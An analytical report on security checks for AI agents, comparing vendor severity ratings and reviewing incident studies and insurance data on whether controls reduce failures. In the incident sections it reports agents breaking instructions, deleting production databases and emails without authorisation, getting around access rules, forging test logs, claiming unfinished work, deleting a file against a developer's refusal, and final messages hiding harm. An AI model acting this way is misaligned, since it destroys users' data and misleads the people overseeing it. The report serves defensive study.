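Palo Alto Networks rates missing authentication as critical, while AWS rates a gateway without authorisation as only high. Trend Micro's *Enable Authorization on AgentCore Gateways* also rates the gateway fault as high. The two faults are similar but not identical, since a gateway controls access to tools and may be reachable only from inside a company. The rating methods also differ, because Palo Alto Networks gives its top label to a fault that could lead to a catastrophe, as an agent open to strangers could, while AWS also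 considers how likely the catastrophe is.

Under AWS's general guidance, publicly accessible resources are usually critical in severity, but AWS labels agent runtimes, browsers and code interpreters on public networks as high.

AWS also assigns different severities to missing records. Its general guidance lists failure to collect forensic information as an example of low severity. Its check for browser session recording is rated medium. Its published sample assessment tool rates missing audit trails as high on a three-level scale, with seven days to fix them. A manager who saw only these labels could not know that the records differ in importance.

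A company that merges findings from several scanners into one list should not sort them by severity label alone. It could relabel everything using one method, which takes work but gives each label a single meaning.

### The help-desk agent's faults in two orders

The vendors assigned two of the labels below. The others come from applying each vendor's published definitions to the invented agent, so another assessor might choose different labels.

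| Fault | AWS's grid | Palo Alto Networks' definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Opens HR files for all 5,000 staff with the technician's credentials | Critical: very easy to exploit, and a compromise is likely | High (vendor's label) |
| Code interpreter on an open network | High (vendor's label) | Critical: the whole HR folder could leave the company |
| No input guardrail | High: somewhat easy to exploit, and a compromise is likely | Critical: a planted instruction could start the same breach |
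| No step limit | Medium: very easy to exploit, but a compromise is highly unlikely | Low: mainly an operational problem |

The credentials fault ranks first under AWS's grid because any employee can exploit it by asking a question. It ranks below the interpreter and guardrail faults under Palo Alto Networks' definitions because those could lead to a larger breach.

For this agent, AWS's order is the better guide, because the credentials determine which files a planted instruction or a harmful program could reach. Narrowing them therefore reduces the damage from the other two faults. Neither order shows that connection, because each fault gets its severity label separately.

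### Do assessors agree with each other?

Research on CVSS gives reason to doubt that severity ratings track harm. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score common kinds of vulnerability with version 3.1. Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on whether a flaw can affect systems beyond the one that contains it, and they did so for every vulnerability tested. If a scorer answers yes, version 3.1 uses a different formula for impact and multiplies the total by 1.08.

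Nine months later, in autumn 2021, 59 of the participants scored two of the same vulnerabilities again. Of these participants, 68% changed the severity level of at least one vulnerability, and 51 of the 118 ratings (43%) moved to a different level.

More years of using CVSS did not make people's scores more accurate. People who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it.

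The study also covered a missing security setting on a website's cookies and a server that discloses details about its software. These faults resemble posture findings more than ordinary software flaws, and neither gives an attacker a direct way in. The cookie setting produced the widest spread of severities in the study, and 15 of the 27 people who scored it twice changed their rating. One participant admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to force a low score. Wunder and colleagues want the organisation that maintains CVSS either to explain how to score such faults or to say that CVSS is unsuitable for them.

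This is a problem for AIVSS because a missing guardrail or step limit is the same kind of fault, and the assessor has to give it a CVSS score before applying the formula. AIVSS then adds ten ratings and a judgement about mitigation, which give assessors more room to disagree. CVSS 4.0 dropped the question that split participants 60 to 40 and scores damage to other systems separately, so the exact results may not carry over.

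Software can avoid some of this inconsistency by fixing the severity of each check in advance, as AWS and Trustabl do. Two scans of the same agent then give the same label, but if the severity was set wrongly, every scan will repeat the error.

### Do the scores predict attacks?

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four scoring systems on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed over four months. The systems were CVSS, a decision tree called SSVC, an index built with machine learning, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. AWS uses EPSS as one input to its exposure findings.

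The four systems agreed with each other about as much as they would by chance. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, every pair scored between −0.01 and 0.03. Only five vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. Some disagreement is expected, because a severe flaw can still be unlikely to attract an attack.

Attackers had exploited 13 of the 600 vulnerabilities. Twelve of the 13 had CVSS scores above 7, but so did more than half of all the vulnerabilities, so attackers had exploited fewer than one in 25 of those with such high scores. EPSS, by contrast, scored most of the exploited vulnerabilities low. It gave nine of the 13 a score below 0.1 and had no score for another three.

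Koscinski and colleagues then examined 1,226 vulnerabilities in a US government catalogue of exploited flaws. Only 19.9% had reached an EPSS score of 0.5 before they entered the catalogue. The researchers conclude that EPSS is unreliable on its own, but a fair test would also include the flaws that nobody exploited. If 1,000 flaws each have a 5% chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 50 of them, even though a perfect forecast would score each one at 0.05. The result does show that a team waiting for a score of 0.5 would usually have acted too late.

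SSVC placed none of the 13 exploited vulnerabilities in its top category when the affected system's importance was set to low, and all 13 when it was set to high. Leaving importance out, as AWS does for its checks, can therefore remove the information that matters most to a particular company. OWASP is working on an SSVC method for agents to use alongside AIVSS.

*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) compared four scoring systems on a model of the Ukrainian power network that was attacked in 2015, and also found strong disagreement among them. One of the four belongs to Lockheed Martin, which employs some of the researchers. The paper notes that damage in industrial networks often depends less on the severity of any single flaw than on the machines that let an attacker move from one part of the network to another. The help-desk agent is a similar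 case, because its credentials let a planted instruction reach the HR folder.

### OWASP's 2026 ranking: votes and incidents

OWASP's 2026 list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models, published in August, is the closest thing to a check against real events. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP also collected 7,714 incident records for this edition from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Classifiers sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. Respan, an AI vendor, reports that the incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and the practitioners' vote for three quarters.

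Prompt injection stayed first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few recorded incidents involved it. The voters may have overestimated the risk, or the record may be incomplete, since a victim may never learn that a hidden instruction caused an agent's behaviour. The incident data don't show which explanation is right. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the project's view that disagreements between the votes and the incident data were more instructive than the agreements.

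In the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that sponsors the project, says that votes and incidents agreed most clearly on "excessive agency", which means giving an agent more power than it should have. That category rose from sixth place to third, which supports prioritizing findings about permissions and powerful tools. "Unbounded consumption", which includes runaway loops, rose from tenth to sixth. That fits poorly with the score of 9 that Trustabl gives a missing iteration limit in LangChain, though the category also covers many other causes of excessive use.

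The ranking can't validate a severity label because it counts incidents by broad category and does not record how many agents had a particular setting without harm. If 500 incidents involved excessive permissions, the danger of that setting would depend on whether 1,000 agents had it or 1,000,000. A vulnerability database also includes flaws that researchers reported before anyone exploited them, so many of the records may involve no damage.

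None of the agent-specific severity labels from AWS, Palo Alto Networks, Trustabl or OWASP appears to have had even the kind of test that Koscinski and colleagues gave CVSS. Such a test needs a list of faults that attackers have exploited. The US government keeps one for software flaws with public identification numbers. A fault such as letting an agent run on its maker's credentials has no such number, so neither that list nor EPSS covers it.

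## Do agents that pass these checks fail less often?

Nobody has shown that agents that pass these checks fail less often. No published study appears to have tracked deployed agents with and without the controls and compared their failures. Experiments on reconstructed incidents do suggest that some controls prevent a great deal of harm, and evidence from ordinary computer security also suggests that such controls help.

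The claim needs exact wording. Take two agents with the same model, job, data and number of tasks, and give the controls to only one of them. The claim is that, over the same period, the agent with the controls will have fewer or smaller failures. For the number of failures, the effect of a control is:

effect = P(failure if someone removes the control) − P(failure if someone adds it)

The claim is true if this difference is above zero. A sandbox mainly limits damage, so the comparison for it should use the average loss instead of the chance of failure.

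Comparing agents that happen to have a sandbox with agents that don't would not isolate the sandbox's effect, because a developer who builds a sandbox may be careful in other ways too. Passing a check probably has a smaller effect on failures than having a control that works, since a badly configured guardrail can pass.

### No long-term comparison of incident rates

In March 2026, Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, acknowledged that no large, long-term study had compared organisations using technically specific AI security frameworks with those relying on broader governance. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* quotes Koyejo as saying the field is too young for such a controlled comparison. No such study seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Koyejo's lab contributed to a briefing from the group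 behind the AIUC-1 standard, and Koyejo co-founded Virtue AI, which has published a case study on controls of this kind. The admission is more credible because it goes against these interests.

The closest evidence is a survey commissioned by Teleport (2026), which sells identity and access controls. It is based on interviews with 205 security and infrastructure leaders in December 2025. Among organisations whose AI systems had more privileges than they needed, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited privileges to what the task required.

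Teleport attributes the gap to access, but other explanations are possible. A company that uses AI in more places may grant more privileges and also have more chances of an incident. A leader who has just dealt with an incident is also more likely to decide that the system had too many privileges. The survey asked about privileges and incidents at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

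### What goes wrong when nobody attacks

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines harm that coding agents caused during ordinary work. It starts from 16,586 fault reports that users posted on the public issue pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which reports described a safety failure and selected 789. People then read those and confirmed 547.

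The table lists the most common kinds of failure and a few rarer ones that relate to the four controls. One incident can count in several rows. Al Hasan and Biswas did not test any controls, so the last column is an inference from their definitions and examples.

| Failure | Share of incidents | What the four controls could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a user's instruction or constraint | 40.4% | Limited some: permissions can protect a named file but can't enforce "keep the existing design" |
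| Destroyed data or code without authorisation | 24.5% | Limited: a sandbox protects other folders, but not the files the agent has to edit |
| Got around access rules | 18.3% | Prevented many, if the operating system had enforced the rules |
| Lost track of earlier context | 16.3% | Nothing |
| Claimed work it had not done | 15.7% | Nothing, if the guardrail reads only the reply |
| Forged evidence, such as test logs | 9.7% | Nothing, for the same reason |
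| Leaked secrets | 8.0% | Prevented many, by keeping credentials out of reach and closing egress |
| Wrote insecure code | 7.5% | Limited some, if an output guardrail scans code |
| Used up computing resources | 2.6% | Limited, through caps on processor time and memory |
| Got stuck in a loop | 0.4% | Cut short by a step limit |

Narrow permissions and sandboxes could have helped with more of these failures than guardrails or step limits. But the study left out attacks, so it can't show how much a filter helps against prompt injection. Loops, which account for two of the 547 incidents, may also be underreported, because a developer who loses a few dollars to a stuck agent may not report it.

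In 15 incidents, a safeguard caused the problem. In one of them, a developer was writing a filter to stop people registering offensive usernames and needed a list of offensive words for it. The agent treated the list as a violation and deleted it, even though the developer had refused permission.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated the severity of 326 of the 547 incidents as high or critical, and 170 involved data loss. More than 65% happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration. They conclude that the risk of a catastrophic failure rises with an agent's freedom to change things. This is plausible, but their data can't establish it. If developers use coding agents mostly for bug fixing and setup, most failures will happen there even if those tasks are no riskier than others. They acknowledge that they can't estimate failure rates for each task.

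### Deleted databases and leaked data

Two other collections cover agents of all kinds. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gathered 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026, of which 199 met its criteria. In 72 of those, an agent did harm outside a test or demonstration. Sixty-two of the 72 had no attacker, and only two were prompt injections. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products were prompt injections.

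*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 events and found a similar divide. Real harm occurred in 87 of the 92 failures with no attacker, but in only five of the 285 events that researchers had disclosed or demonstrated.

The table below shows how the four controls might have affected six failures in ordinary use. The Azure case comes from Al Hasan and Biswas, and the other five come from Wang and colleagues. The right-hand column is again an inference.

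| What happened | Likely effect of the controls |
|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes | Credentials without rights to production data would have prevented it |
| Claude Code ran a command that removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club | Narrower credentials would have prevented it, as might a rule holding destructive commands for approval |
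| An OpenClaw assistant condensed its history, lost the instruction only to suggest deletions, and deleted more than 200 emails | Access to the mailbox without the right to delete would have prevented it |
| Coding agents published internal screenshots through employees' accounts | A credential that can't publish would have prevented it; delegated permission would not |
| A wallet agent transferred $441,000 in cryptocurrency by mistake | An output guardrail with a maximum payment would have limited the loss |
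| An agent set up an oversized database on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the developer received a $2,400 bill six months later | None; the developer needed a spending limit with the cloud provider |

Narrower credentials would have prevented four of the six. An injection filter would have prevented none, because they did not involve injected instructions. Arnav Garg of Rubrik, quoted in IT Brew's *Agentic AI*, argues that even the best guardrails would not have stopped some well-known failures, because the faults were in tools, configuration and networks. Rubrik sells security products, but the harm recorded in the two collections supports his point.

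### Rebuilt incidents, with and without the cause

Wang and colleagues also ran experiments, which provide the best causal evidence so far. They rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline in 108 versions, nearly all of which had a matched control that lacked only the suspected cause. According to the published account, the Replit incident happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. So the rebuilt project ran its tests on the production database, while the matched control ran them on a temporary one. Software then checked the final state of the files and records for harm.

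Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the suspected cause, and in at most 1% without it. In the Replit case, the agents wiped the production records in about half the sessions, but in none of the 15 control sessions.

About half of the rebuilt incidents also ran with defences taken from the original reports or the vendors' fixes. For some, the researchers wrote a harder variant designed to get past the defence. Adding up the results for all five models gives:

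| Defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm in the harder variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, labels or a model that monitors actions | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as allowlists, narrow credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Approval by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

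The defences probably did better here than they would in a company. The researchers chose each one knowing what had gone wrong, but a company has to choose before the failure. The simulated user approved only what the task required and never got tired, unlike the Claude Code users who approved about 93% of requests. Requiring approval also lowered the share of tasks finished. One model, GPT-5.6-luna, finished seven of 27 tasks (26%) with approval, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence.

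The benefit of a control also depends on the model and the product around it. Wang and colleagues ran ten of the rebuilt incidents, all destructive, through OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each product caused harm in only three of 30 sessions, all in the same incident, in which an agent copied placeholders for files stored in iCloud and then deleted files. Neither product wiped the Replit database, because both asked for permission first.

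Simulations without real agents are much weaker evidence. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) reports incidents in 2.5% of simulated cases with weak controls and 0.3% with layered ones. Those rates depend on the simulation's assumptions about how well each control works, so they can't confirm those assumptions.

### What incident reports leave out

Like the incident counts behind OWASP's ranking, these reports leave out the agents that ran without a failure, and that omission can reverse a comparison. Suppose there were 30 reported failures among 10,000 agents without a sandbox and 10 among 1,000 agents with one. The sandboxed agents would have fewer reported failures but a higher failure rate, 1% compared with 0.3%.

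*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) found open egress in 19 of 22 incidents, but it has no comparison group of environments where nothing went wrong. The count alone therefore can't show how much closing egress reduces the risk, though closing it is still sensible because it blocks a known route.

The way incidents become public can also create a false pattern. In the registry compiled by Kumar and colleagues, real harm occurred in 8% of the records for assistants that needed a person's approval and 54% of those for fully autonomous systems. This difference is weak evidence that human approval prevents harm, because almost all the records for approval-based assistants came from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve real harm whatever the agent's design. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry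 to estimate failure rates or the effect of a control.

Many failures never reach a database. A company may keep a failure private or may not know about it. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. A company that relies on its agents' summaries would miss many such failures, while one with good logs would find more and could appear less safe.

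Published reports can also be wrong or incomplete. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records. Two more records contradicted their sources, including a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Reports seldom include the model version, the agent's instructions or the tool result just before the harmful action. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, notes that there is no standard for reporting security incidents involving AI agents.

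### What insurers found in ordinary computer security

Insurers know which of their customers made a claim and often which controls those customers had. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched companies' security questionnaires with a year of claims and reported incidents, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, the insurance broker calculated a "signal strength":

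signal strength = P(incident without the control) / P(incident with the control)

The table gives some of the results. A value of 2 means companies without the control were twice as likely to have an incident. The last column is an inference about which practice for agents is most similar to each control.

| Control | Signal strength | Companies that had it | Closest counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
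| Software that enforces secure settings | 5.58 | 96% | Posture checks with automatic repair |
| Managing administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% | Narrow credentials |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% | Prompt repair of findings |
| Testing email attachments in a sandbox | 1.56 | 75% | Input guardrail |
| Multi-factor authentication (MFA), used broadly | 1.44 | Not given | Sign-in |

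The top result seems to support posture checks, but it depends on the 4% of companies that didn't enforce secure settings. Companies that lack a control almost every other company has may have many other weaknesses. Marsh McLennan also examined each control separately, so the effect measured for one control can include the effects of others that usually accompany it.

A control that does nothing could still score well. Take 1,000 careful companies, of which 1% have an incident each year, and 1,000 careless ones, of which 4% do. Suppose 90% of the careful companies and 30% of the careless ones buy a useless product:

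- With the product: 900 careful companies have 9 incidents and 300 careless ones have 12, which is 21 incidents in 1,200 companies, or 1.75%.
- Without it: 100 careful companies have one incident and 700 careless ones have 28, which is 29 in 800, or 3.6%.

The signal strength is about 2.1, close to the value for fixing high-severity flaws quickly. A ratio of this size could come from selection alone, although there are good technical reasons to expect quick repairs to work.

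*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies of real organisations or accounts, none of them a randomised trial. Reducing what attackers can reach and fixing flaws quickly were consistently the two most effective measures. In one of these studies, by Gandal and colleagues, adopting six basic controls was associated with a fall from 80% to 42% in the share of firms reporting attacks.

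The review also reports that companies with MFA were less likely to pay a ransom after an attack (69% paid, compared with 81% of those without it). This suggests selection, because MFA doesn't help a company restore its files. Companies with MFA were probably better prepared in general. Selection can also hide a benefit. Financial firms suffer many attacks despite strong controls because attackers target them more often.

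Meyer and colleagues found that MFA cut the risk of compromise for individual Microsoft accounts by 99%, but it was the weakest of the controls Marsh McLennan compared across whole companies. Patchy adoption may explain part of the difference. The review concludes that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one.

Koyejo used MFA as an analogy for agents, arguing that specific, auditable controls reduced breaches in ways that high-level policies could not. The review supports this for individual accounts, but for whole organisations it supports the more cautious claim that MFA helps if they apply it consistently.

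More recent insurance data also link wider coverage to a lower likelihood of a breach. Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan research finds cyber incident response planning reduces breach likelihood* relays Marsh McLennan's 2025 finding on software that detects attacks on individual computers. A company's likelihood of a breach was 10% lower for each additional 25% of its workstations and laptops that had this software. Marsh McLennan also found that companies with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than those with other MFA. A check that records only whether a control is present would miss both differences.

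### How far this carries over to agents

The evidence for narrow permissions applies best to agents. A confused agent, like an attacker with a stolen password, can do only what its credentials allow, so the reason for limiting administrator rights also applies to agents. The result for enforced settings is relevant too, but the enforcement software restores the correct setting. A posture check may only report the wrong one, which has no effect unless someone acts on the report.

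The insurance data apply less well to guardrails. An email filter looks for hostile attachments, while a guardrail has to recognise hostile instructions in ordinary language. A guardrail's results on one set of agent tasks also do little to predict its results on another. The insurance data include no counterpart to step limits.

Cyber insurance also mostly concerns attacks, whereas most of the real harm Wang and colleagues recorded involved no attacker. Fixing software flaws quickly would not have stopped an agent with valid credentials from deleting the wrong database.

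### Why a trial would need thousands of agents

A randomised trial would solve the selection problem by assigning the controls by chance. Suppose 2% of agents have a serious failure each year and the controls halve that to 1%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false positive. The standard formula for the number of agents in each group is:

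```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
  = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001
  ≈ 2,300
```

Here p₁ is the failure rate without the controls and p₂ is the rate with them. The trial would need about 4,600 agents, half of them running without the controls for a year. The expected result is about 46 failures without the controls and 23 with them.

If 0.2% of agents had a serious failure each year and the controls halved that rate, each group would need about 23,500 agents. If 2% had a serious failure and the controls cut that rate by a quarter, each group would need about 10,800. Testing the four controls separately could require even more agents, since each control would probably have a smaller effect than all four combined.

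The formula also applies only if failures are independent, but agents in the same company share administrators, permissions and habits. If a trial assigned whole companies to each group, with 50 agents per company and a correlation of 0.05 between failures in the same company, the required number would rise by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, to about 8,000 agents per group.

Companies may also refuse to leave agents unprotected for a year, and those that agree may replace the model halfway through. Wang and colleagues avoided the need for a large sample by building situations in which failure was common. If harm occurs in 25% of sessions with a hazard and 1% without it, about 30 sessions in each group are enough to detect the difference. Their experiments can therefore show that a hazard causes harm, but not how often a deployed agent encounters it.

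### Could passing a check increase the risk?

A passed check may lead managers to supervise an agent less closely or give it more work. Teleport found that 72% of organisations confident in their AI deployments had an incident, compared with 33% of those that were not. False confidence could explain the difference, but confident organisations may just run more AI. Teleport also didn't ask whether organisations' confidence came from passing checks.

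Deploying more agents could still cancel out the benefit of the controls. If the controls halve each agent's chance of failure and the company then deploys twice as many agents, it should expect as many failures as before. It would get more work done, but it would not have reduced its total risk.

Checks can find serious faults before anyone uses the agent, when repairs are cheap. For example, someone could have found the shared database in the Replit case by reading the project's settings. Suppose narrowing the help-desk agent's credentials costs $100 and a leak of the HR folder would cost $50,000. The repair is worth making if it lowers the chance of a leak by more than 0.2 percentage points, and we don't need a trial to believe that it would.

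False confidence is more dangerous with some controls than with others. If an agent's credential can't open the HR folder, the agent stays out of it even when staff supervise it less closely. But a guardrail that shows as "on" may catch almost nothing, so a manager who reduces supervision because of it could leave the company worse off than if it had never run the check.
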